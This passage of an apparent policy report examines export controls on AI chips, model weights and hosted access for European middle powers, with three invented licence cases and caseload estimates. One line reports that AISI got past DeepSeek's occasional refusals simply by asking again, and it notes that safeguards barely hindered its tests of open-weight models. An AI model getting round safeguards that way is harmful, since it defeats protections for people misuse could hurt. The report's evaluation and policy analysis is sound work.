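The EU bypassed the veto in September 2025 by adding items to its common dual-use list. By law the European Commission may add items only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes or in treaties. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) justifies the additions by stating that on 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control these items. This is a loose reading of the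 law, because Wassenaar itself had not agreed to control them and Cyprus is not a member. But neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected within the two months allowed.

The new entries include quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, some advanced chips and peptide synthesisers. Seven member states, including Sweden and the Netherlands, had already written national lists that could differ in wording and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Because goods move freely inside the EU, a company could buy an item in a country that controlled it and export it from one that did not. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the Commission called this "forum shopping".

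The United Kingdom adopted similar entries in December 2025, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). A group of like-minded suppliers can therefore agree on a list without Russia and put it into law within months. But the EU's method relied on the consent of all 27 member states, so one government could probably block the next addition.

Norway and Switzerland lose influence under this arrangement. Each has a veto in Wassenaar, as Russia does, but neither has a vote in the EU, and Norway adopts the EU's list as its own. When the Swiss Federal Council extended its export exemptions to all EU members in 2026, one reason it gave was that they apply the same harmonised lists and principles as Switzerland. If the EU adds more items on its own, Switzerland will have to add them too, or that reason will no longer hold.

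Adding model weights to the Wassenaar list would require Russia's agreement. Even if Russia agreed, the listing would not bind China, whose developers publish the strongest open-weight models. The EU's method avoids the need for Russia's agreement, but it would not bind China either.

### Refusal notices and the rule against undercutting

For military equipment, EU states also tell one another about individual refusals. Before licensing a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years, a state must consult that member. It may still approve the sale, but it must then explain why. Wassenaar has a weaker rule for dual-use items, under which a member that approves a sale another member refused must report it within 60 days of the approval.

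In 2025, Sweden received 108 refusal notices from other EU member states and Norway, and sent one, about Vietnam. It began two consultations, and no other state consulted it.

Sweden issued only one notice, but most of the ISP's negative answers are informal and produce none. The French office could therefore approve a French company's sale to a buyer that Sweden had turned away, without knowing that it was undercutting Sweden. The published figures also leave out how often a state consults and then approves the sale anyway, so outsiders cannot tell how well the rule works.

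Governments would have to send notices of refused AI exports faster, because a provider can open an account in minutes. The notices would also have to describe the customer and the intended use, since two companies' models are never identical. If Norway refused to let a company adapt a model for a foreign interior ministry, a notice sent within a day or two could reach the Swedish or French licensing office before a competitor signed the contract.

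Sweden has also applied to join a French-German agreement with nearly the opposite purpose. Germany stopped licensing arms for Saudi Arabia in late 2018, after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and this held up British and French sales of weapons with German parts. In 2019 France and Germany agreed that neither would normally block the other's exports of jointly developed weapons unless its own direct interests or national security were at stake. They also agreed not to review most parts separately if the parts made up less than 20 per cent of the finished product's value. Spain joined later.

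According to Nordic Defence Sector, a Swedish government inquiry recommended in December 2024 that Sweden join the agreement, and the defence industry association SOFF welcomed the idea. Sweden applied in September 2025. If the three countries accept Sweden, France will usually decide whether a French missile with a few Swedish parts may go to a monarchy that would do badly under the Swedish democracy criterion. In return, Swedish firms will be safer suppliers, and Switzerland's experience with Germany shows how valuable that is. But refusal notices give stricter states some influence over looser ones, and the agreement takes much of that influence away.

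### Dutch lithography machines

The best example of joint restraint in AI concerns lithography machines, which make chips by using light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship one to China lapse. No other company could fill the order, and ASML has never sold such a machine to a Chinese customer.

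In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict some older machines too. Japan's agreement mattered because the Japanese company Nikon competes with ASML in that range. The Japanese rules took effect in July and the Dutch rules in September, and Chinese chipmakers used the months before then to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose to 46 per cent in the third quarter of 2023.

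The United States then went further without its partners. In October 2023 it extended its controls to two even older generations of machines that only ASML makes, according to WorldECR. The Netherlands had cooperated twice but had no say in this step. The restraint worked, mainly because there were only one or two suppliers to persuade. Anyone with a strong model and a website can supply model weights, so there could be many more suppliers to persuade.

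### What middle powers bring to AI

Middle powers are states with advanced industry and some diplomatic weight that can't set world rules alone. The Netherlands has the strongest position among those in Europe, but it also depends on other countries. The light sources in the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines come from its subsidiary in San Diego, which gives Washington a legal basis for controlling their export, and the mirrors come from the German company Zeiss.

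Norway and Sweden offer cheap electricity, a cool climate and land. A project near Narvik, announced in July 2025, planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. If they were all B300s, they would have about 500 times the computing power that the November 2026 rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese-owned companies without a licence. Investors can choose another country before they build, but afterwards they can't move the site, and Norway can tax it, inspect it or limit its electricity supply. Norway could probably treat an investor harshly only once, because later investors would take that into account when choosing where to build.

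Switzerland has shown that a small country can train its own model, though it used a supercomputer with American-designed chips. The largest version of Apertus, the Swiss open-weight model of 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate, six operations per parameter per token, puts its training compute at about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This is roughly a seventieth of the estimate for Grok 3. Apertus performed about as well as Meta's open models of 2024.

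US export rules apply to nearly all the advanced chips in these countries. The November 2026 rule rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that it kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Under that scope, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can fall under US export law wherever it goes. A Norwegian company that owns its servers outright may therefore need the US government's permission to change how it uses them.

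European governments have some influence when they complain together, as they did about the AI Diffusion Rule, although industry protests probably had more influence in that case.

### How far open-weight models trail

Any control on weights also depends on how soon someone publishes an equivalent model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by finding when a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

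Estimates of the gap vary with the method. Since January 2026 it has averaged four months on a general index from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI, its British counterpart, did the same for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a later figure for hacking.

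| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be wider than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. When Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even when the tasks were well defined. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, however, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that recent open models can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic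 for. Closed developers also have unreleased models, so the gap to the best existing model is wider still.

A refusal to export weights therefore delays a buyer by three months to perhaps a year. If the licensing office takes 65 days to decide, as Norway's did for the median dual-use case in late 2025, the decision alone uses up 70 per cent of a 93-day lead. An honest buyer would do better to wait for an open-weight model than to apply for a licence.

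The delay is still useful if people use it to prepare. AISI describes it as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the open-weight models, and AISI got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again.

The history of Fable 5 shows that a restriction on one model can lose most of its effect within months. On 16 June 2026, four days after the US directive took the model offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) presented as a match for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agentic work. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2 about level with a model from December 2025, so it was a partial replacement at best. By 4 November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score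 than Fable 5. That score doesn't prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good at hacking, but a permanent ban on exporting Fable 5 would by now withhold little except its cyber skills.

This is the AI version of undercutting. The EU's consultation rule would not help, because a developer who publishes weights has no buyer for another state to warn about. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing, the general gap would immediately double to the American figure of about six months. A few companies in China therefore have more influence than the Norwegian government over how useful a Norwegian control on weights would be.

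### Joining an American system

Middle powers can respond in three main ways, and a government may choose differently for chips, weights and hosted access. The US government is the main advocate of a licensing system that it would lead. The AI Diffusion Rule offered allies easier access in return for meeting American security conditions. In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, a looser declaration on AI supply chains that Japan and South Korea signed at the start. The Dutch government has not endorsed a general US-led system, but it came close to taking part in one through its decisions on ASML in 2019 and 2023.

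The best argument for joining is that American law already applies to the chips. A separate Norwegian licence for the same servers would add paperwork but little control. A partner might get early warning and a chance to correct a bad rule. Joint enforcement would also help to stop smuggling, since a chip that disappears from Malaysia may pass through several countries.

Partners have had little protection from American decisions. Washington extended the lithography controls nine months after its agreement with the Dutch, and the June directive cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency along with everyone else. A written promise of notice would help, but how Washington treats its partners in the next emergency would be better evidence. If allied hospitals and network defenders kept their access, or got it back within a day or two, joining would look much more attractive. A widening gap between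 American and Chinese models would also make joining more attractive, because access to the American models would be worth more.

### A group of middle powers

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for a separate group. He argued that middle powers are in a weak position when they negotiate alone with a great power, and that like-minded democracies should cooperate on AI so that they don't have to choose between the great powers and the big technology companies. The European Commission has argued more narrowly that the lack of a common EU voice exposes individual member states to pressure.

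Such a group could agree on the terms its members will accept from AI providers, such as 90 days' notice before a policy change and continued access for hospitals and public agencies in an emergency. Its members could also share refusal notices with each other. The matching British and EU lists of 2025 show that countries can coordinate outside the old regimes without merging their licensing offices.

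The group's bargaining power is harder to use than it looks. A Dutch threat to stop servicing ASML's machines would mainly affect chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and carrying it out would soon leave the group's own members short of chips. The members also have different priorities. Norway wants tenants for its data centres, the Netherlands wants to sell machines, and Switzerland has to stay neutral. They may have more influence as customers than as suppliers, because American AI companies want European revenue and might accept the group's terms to keep it.

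The strongest evidence for this approach would be a case in which members kept to a shared refusal even though one of them could have profited by breaking it. The EU could provide some evidence now by publishing how often its members license exports that another member has refused. If they often do, a looser group is unlikely to do better. A contract in which a provider accepted the group's terms after turning down a single country would also be strong evidence for the approach.

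### Backing open models

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the software organisation Mozilla, argues for open models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to the Swiss public model and to farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. He argues that none of these users could have rented what they now own. Nobody can withdraw a model that runs on its user's own computers, and even AISI, which worries about misuse, lists this as a benefit. Open models are also cheap. AISI's longest hacking test cost about $85 per run with Anthropic's models and an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2.

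On this view, export controls on model weights mostly hurt the country that imposes them, since buyers will have an open-weight model of similar quality within months. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The strongest objection to open models is that publication is permanent. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, nobody can take it back or see who is using it. A country that backs open models also replaces one dependence with another unless it trains its own. The best open models are Chinese, Apertus is far behind them, and the chips needed to run any of them are mostly subject to American law.

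Declining to adopt weight controls is reasonable if the gap stays at three to six months and defenders regularly fix the flaws that new models find before the gap closes. That decision would be much harder to defend if someone used an open-weight model for a serious attack that closed models' safeguards would have stopped. Investigators may struggle to recognise such a case, though, because no provider has a record of the requests when an attacker runs the model privately.

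## Three AI licence applications worked through

Even if supplier countries agree on common rules, licensing officers still have to apply them to individual cases. The three applicants below are invented, as are their contracts, shareholders and customers, but the chip speeds, thresholds and licensing figures are real. One application is for a chip rental, to which Norwegian and American rules are already relevant. The other two assume that the developer's country requires a licence to export its most capable models, whether the developer sends the weights or sells hosted access.

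### Renting 2,000 chips to a Singapore company

A data centre in northern Norway has 2,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 250 servers. Its operator wants to rent all of them for three years to a Singapore company that resells computing power. The Singapore company's founders own 30 per cent of it, a Chinese games company 35 per cent, an Emirati fund 20 per cent and a Californian venture fund 15 per cent. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the contract is worth about $53 million a year. The Singapore company's revenue last year was $6 million.

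The officer can quickly calculate the size of the installation from NVIDIA's published speed for the B300. At that speed, each B300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 60,000, so 2,000 of them have 120 million, ten times the 12 million TPP that a data centre may rent to Chinese-headquartered companies without a US licence.

The result depends heavily on the chip.

| Chip | TPP of 2,000 chips | Compared with 12 million |
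|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 10 million | 83% |
| H100 or H200 | About 32 million | 2.6 times |
| B300 | 120 million | 10 times |

The H100 and H200 share a row because they contain the same processor, as IFP, an American think tank, explains. The H200 has better memory and runs finished models faster, but TPP doesn't count memory. TPP also overstates how useful the B300 is for training, because the chip's high figure comes from 4-bit arithmetic that Nvidia promotes mainly for running models. Two hundred B300s would probably make a weaker training cluster than 760 H100s, although the US rule treats them as equal.

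Norway's authority here is less clear. Renting out chips normally needs no Norwegian licence unless the work directly serves a foreign military. But the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' regulations cover services "related to" listed products, and they let the licensing directorate, DEKSA, decide doubtful cases. If the B300 is on Norway's list, DEKSA could decide that renting it out is a related service. This would stretch the wording, since the customer only uses the chip remotely. In this example, DEKSA does so anyway because otherwise only the US rule would apply and the data centre would have to do all the checking.

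The destination is not a reason to refuse the licence. Singapore is at peace, and Sweden granted 43 dual-use licences for exports there in 2025 and refused one, according to the Swedish Government.

Checking the buyer takes longer. The officer asks for the shareholders' agreement and learns that the Chinese investor appoints two of the five directors and can veto contracts above $10 million. The investor can block this rental but can't run the company, so the company probably has no Chinese parent. One more director appointed by the investor could change that, so the licence should require the company to report any change in its board or shareholders.

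If the company did count as Chinese, it could rent 200 of the Norwegian chips without a US licence, but it would need one to buy a single chip, even if it kept the chip in the same building. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's notice, reports that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need a licence to receive advanced chips. That requirement has no 12 million TPP allowance.

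Next the officer asks how a company with $6 million in revenue will pay $53 million. The company answers that three customers have promised to pay in advance. A Singapore online shop wants 500 chips, an Australian film studio wants 300, and a two-year-old marketing firm in Hong Kong wants 1,200. Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. The marketing firm's order alone totals 72 million TPP, six times the threshold.

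The officer approves the rental for the shop and the studio. All Chinese-headquartered customers together may use at most 24 servers (192 chips, about 11.5 million TPP) unless the United States licenses more. A 25th server would put them exactly at the threshold, with no margin for a counting mistake. The Singapore company may decide the deal is no longer worth signing, since its largest customer has lost most of its chips.

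The most important condition is that nobody gets a login until the data centre knows who owns the customer and who is paying. The most likely failure is that the marketing firm returns as a new customer registered in Dubai, which would show up as a payment from an account that doesn't belong to the named customer. The data centre can't see this because it receives only one monthly payment from the Singapore company, so the licence has to give an auditor access to the company's bank records.

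The officer could also ask Singapore about the company. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Singapore wants trusted access to chips for its companies and says it will act against those that break its laws, so it has a reason to answer quickly. An investigation across several countries would be slower. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators did little to help with its own inquiries despite repeated requests.

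### Installing model weights for a Gulf government

An American developer wants to install its newest model in a data centre owned by the government of a Gulf monarchy with five million residents. The government plans to use the model to answer questions about taxes and health care. It wants its own copy so that residents' medical questions stay in the country, which is reasonable. It has set aside 128 servers with eight chips each.

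The officer can check whether the quantity fits the purpose. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one of its eight-chip servers generated about 14,800 tokens a second on average, or roughly 38 billion a month. If every resident asked ten questions a month and received answers of 1,000 tokens, the service would generate 50 billion tokens a month, which 1.3 such servers could handle. If the model were five times slower and the load in busy hours were three times the average, the government would need about 20 servers. It says the other 108 are room for "future public services".

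In 2025 Sweden routinely licensed dual-use exports to the Gulf, but a request to sell a new weapon there would have been unusual. It granted 13 licences to sell military equipment to six Gulf monarchies, all involving follow-on deliveries for equipment the buyer already had. For dual-use items it granted 89 licences for the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia alone. The model is a dual-use item, but the officer has little experience to draw on, since Sweden granted no licences at all that year in the computer category of the dual-use list.

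The officer knows who the buyer is but not which parts of the government will use the model. The application names only the finance and health ministries, yet the interior ministry shares the data centre and its network.

The officer refuses the application for the newest model on security grounds. Several foreign intelligence services would be interested in the model, and the officer doubts that the data centre could keep them out. Encryption would not stop the government itself, which controls the building. The officer instead offers a licence for the version from a year earlier. Anyone can probably download an open-weight model about as good as that version, so a stolen copy would do much less damage. Under the licence, the developer may install the older version, encrypted, on 20 servers, and its engineers may help to run it.

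The developer will object that the government can turn the offer down and download a Chinese model with no conditions on police use. This is a good objection, and the main reason for offering the older model instead of refusing outright. The government may still accept the offer, because it would get the developer's engineers, regular corrections and someone to hold responsible for mistakes.

The most important condition is that the developer issues keys for 20 named servers and renews them every month. The most likely failure is that the interior ministry starts using the model to sort messages or police files, which would take only a new login. Heavy use at night would be the sign of this, because residents ask about their taxes mostly during the day, while a job that works through millions of messages can run overnight. The developer's engineers would see the night use, so the licence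 should require them to report it.

Suppose the authority learns after a year that the police have been using the model.

| What happened during the year | Can the authority undo it? |
|---|---|
| The model ran on the 20 servers | Yes, within a month, when the keys expire |
| Engineers helped and the developer sent corrections | Yes, at once for future help |
| Someone copied the decrypted weights | No |
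| The government trained a smaller model on the answers | No |
| The police sorted files and identified people | No |

Ending the licence would have a limited effect, because after another year of open-weight releases the government could probably replace the model with a better one within a few weeks. It also would not undo the harm to people the police had already identified, so the officer has to take police use seriously before granting the licence.

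### Hosted access for a Brazilian bank

A bank in São Paulo with 30 million customers wants 40 of its security staff to test its payment systems with a hosted model that can find and exploit software flaws. The provider offers this version of the model, which has fewer safeguards, only to approved organisations. The bank has named the 40 employees, listed its network addresses and included six software suppliers whose systems connect to its own.

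The reason for the request is plausible. In July 2025 thieves took more than R$500 million from Brazilian financial institutions through C&M Software, a company that connects smaller banks to the central bank's payment system. Police arrested a C&M employee, who they said had sold his login to the thieves for about R$15,000.

Sweden names Brazil among the countries with which it most wants to develop military equipment. But the EU's general licence for dual-use exports doesn't cover Brazil, and Swedish officers granted 47 individual licences for exports there in 2025. The American worry about chips diverted through Brazil doesn't apply to the bank, which would receive no chips. The officer has no objection to the country.

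The bank is also a good end user. A telephone call to Brazil's central bank, which supervises it, confirms that it exists and employs the person who signed the application. Each of the six suppliers must agree in writing to the tests, since the bank has no right to attack another company's systems. Four agree, and the officer approves the licence for one year, leaving out the other two.

The licence could require the provider to block any test outside the approved addresses. This would stop a dishonest employee from attacking another bank, but it would not prevent the most likely crime, judging by the C&M case. A thief who buys an employee's login would want to rob this bank, and its systems are all on the approved list.

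The most important condition is therefore that a second employee books every test in advance and the provider refuses any test without a booking. The most likely failure is a thief using a stolen login, perhaps helped by a dishonest employee who books the test. The provider could detect this by sending the bank's head of security a list of bookings and refused requests every evening, to check for refused requests with no booking and bookings they don't recognise. If something looked wrong, the provider could close one login and leave the other 39 working.

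Emergency repairs are the main difficulty with this condition. Staff at a bank under attack on a Sunday night can't wait for a colleague to approve each test. The licence could let the head of security suspend the booking rule for 24 hours, with immediate notice to the provider.

### Which applications need an officer

| Application | Decision | Condition that matters most | Likeliest failure | Sign of failure |
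|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for the Singapore company | Approve, with a cap on Chinese-headquartered customers | Known owner and payer for every login | A rejected customer returns under a new name | Payment from an unknown account |
| Weights for the Gulf government | Refuse the newest model, offer a year-old one | Monthly keys for 20 servers | The police use the model | Heavy use at night |
| Hosted access for the Brazilian bank | Approve for one year | Second employee books each test | A thief uses a stolen login | A test nobody at the bank recognises |

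An exemption for partner countries modelled on the EU's general licence would not apply to any of these applications, because it covers none of the three destinations. It would apply to some close variants, such as a Finnish weather institute seeking the 2,000 chips or a Canadian bank seeking the hosted model, where an officer would learn little from a full application.

Singapore itself was not the problem, but adding it to the partner list would have been a mistake, because the exemption would have skipped the questions that uncovered the Hong Kong customer. According to Garekar, the US exemption for American companies will create a two-tier market in Singapore, because American cloud companies avoid the licences that local operators need for chips. Morrison Foerster's account suggests that this exemption covers only the new requirement for the five countries, so an American company that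 rented too many chips to a Chinese customer would still need a licence.

A general licence would suit the Brazilian bank. It could cover banks, hospitals and electricity companies that a public regulator supervises, in any country that isn't under embargo and has no serious record of state hacking. The provider would notify the authority once, check each customer and apply the booking rule. The authority would then inspect the provider's records instead of reading the bank's application. A provider that earns money from each approval may accept customers too readily, but an auditor can check for this by calling the regulators of a few dozen customers.

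A general licence should never cover the export of weights to the Gulf government, because there would be few such applications and the authority could undo very little after a mistake.

### The caseload if every foreign customer applied

The number of foreign businesses that use hosted models is not public, so any estimate needs assumptions. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers. If half of them are foreign and each applies once a year, this one provider's customers would submit 150,000 applications a year, or about 600 every working day.

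Sweden's ISP received 2,952 military equipment cases and 988 dual-use cases in 2025, a total of 3,940, or about 16 every working day. These include tender notices and permits to manufacture as well as export applications. The AI caseload would be 38 times as large. It would be much larger under almost any assumption about foreign customers, since the two caseloads would be equal only if about 1.3 per cent of Anthropic's business customers were foreign.

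The ISP also received 1,987 foreign investment cases, so its 124 employees handled about 48 cases each. At that pace, 150,000 applications would need about 3,100 people. Norway's DEKSA received about 124 cases per permanent employee, a pace at which the same work would need about 1,200 people. The ISP has more than tripled in size since 2022 and hired 47 people in 2025. At 47 hires a year, it would need more than 60 years to reach 3,100 people, even if nobody left.

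Individual licences become manageable if they apply only to the restricted version of a model. If half of the 2,000 applicants in the earlier example are foreign, and a general licence covers three quarters of those, about 250 would need individual licences. Three quarters is roughly the share of Sweden's goods exports that goes to the EU and the nine countries under the EU's general licence.

| Who must apply each year | Applications | Compared with the ISP's 3,940 cases |
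|---|---|---|
| Every foreign business customer of one provider | 150,000 | 38 times as many |
| Every foreign applicant for one restricted model | 1,000 | 25% |
| The same applicants, with a general licence for three quarters | 250 | 6% |

At the ISP's pace, five or six people could decide 250 applications a year and spend more than four working days on each. Three providers with similar models would generate about 750 applications, which would require about 16 people. The number of applications could be much higher if providers moved more abilities into their restricted versions, since ordinary customers would then have a reason to apply too.
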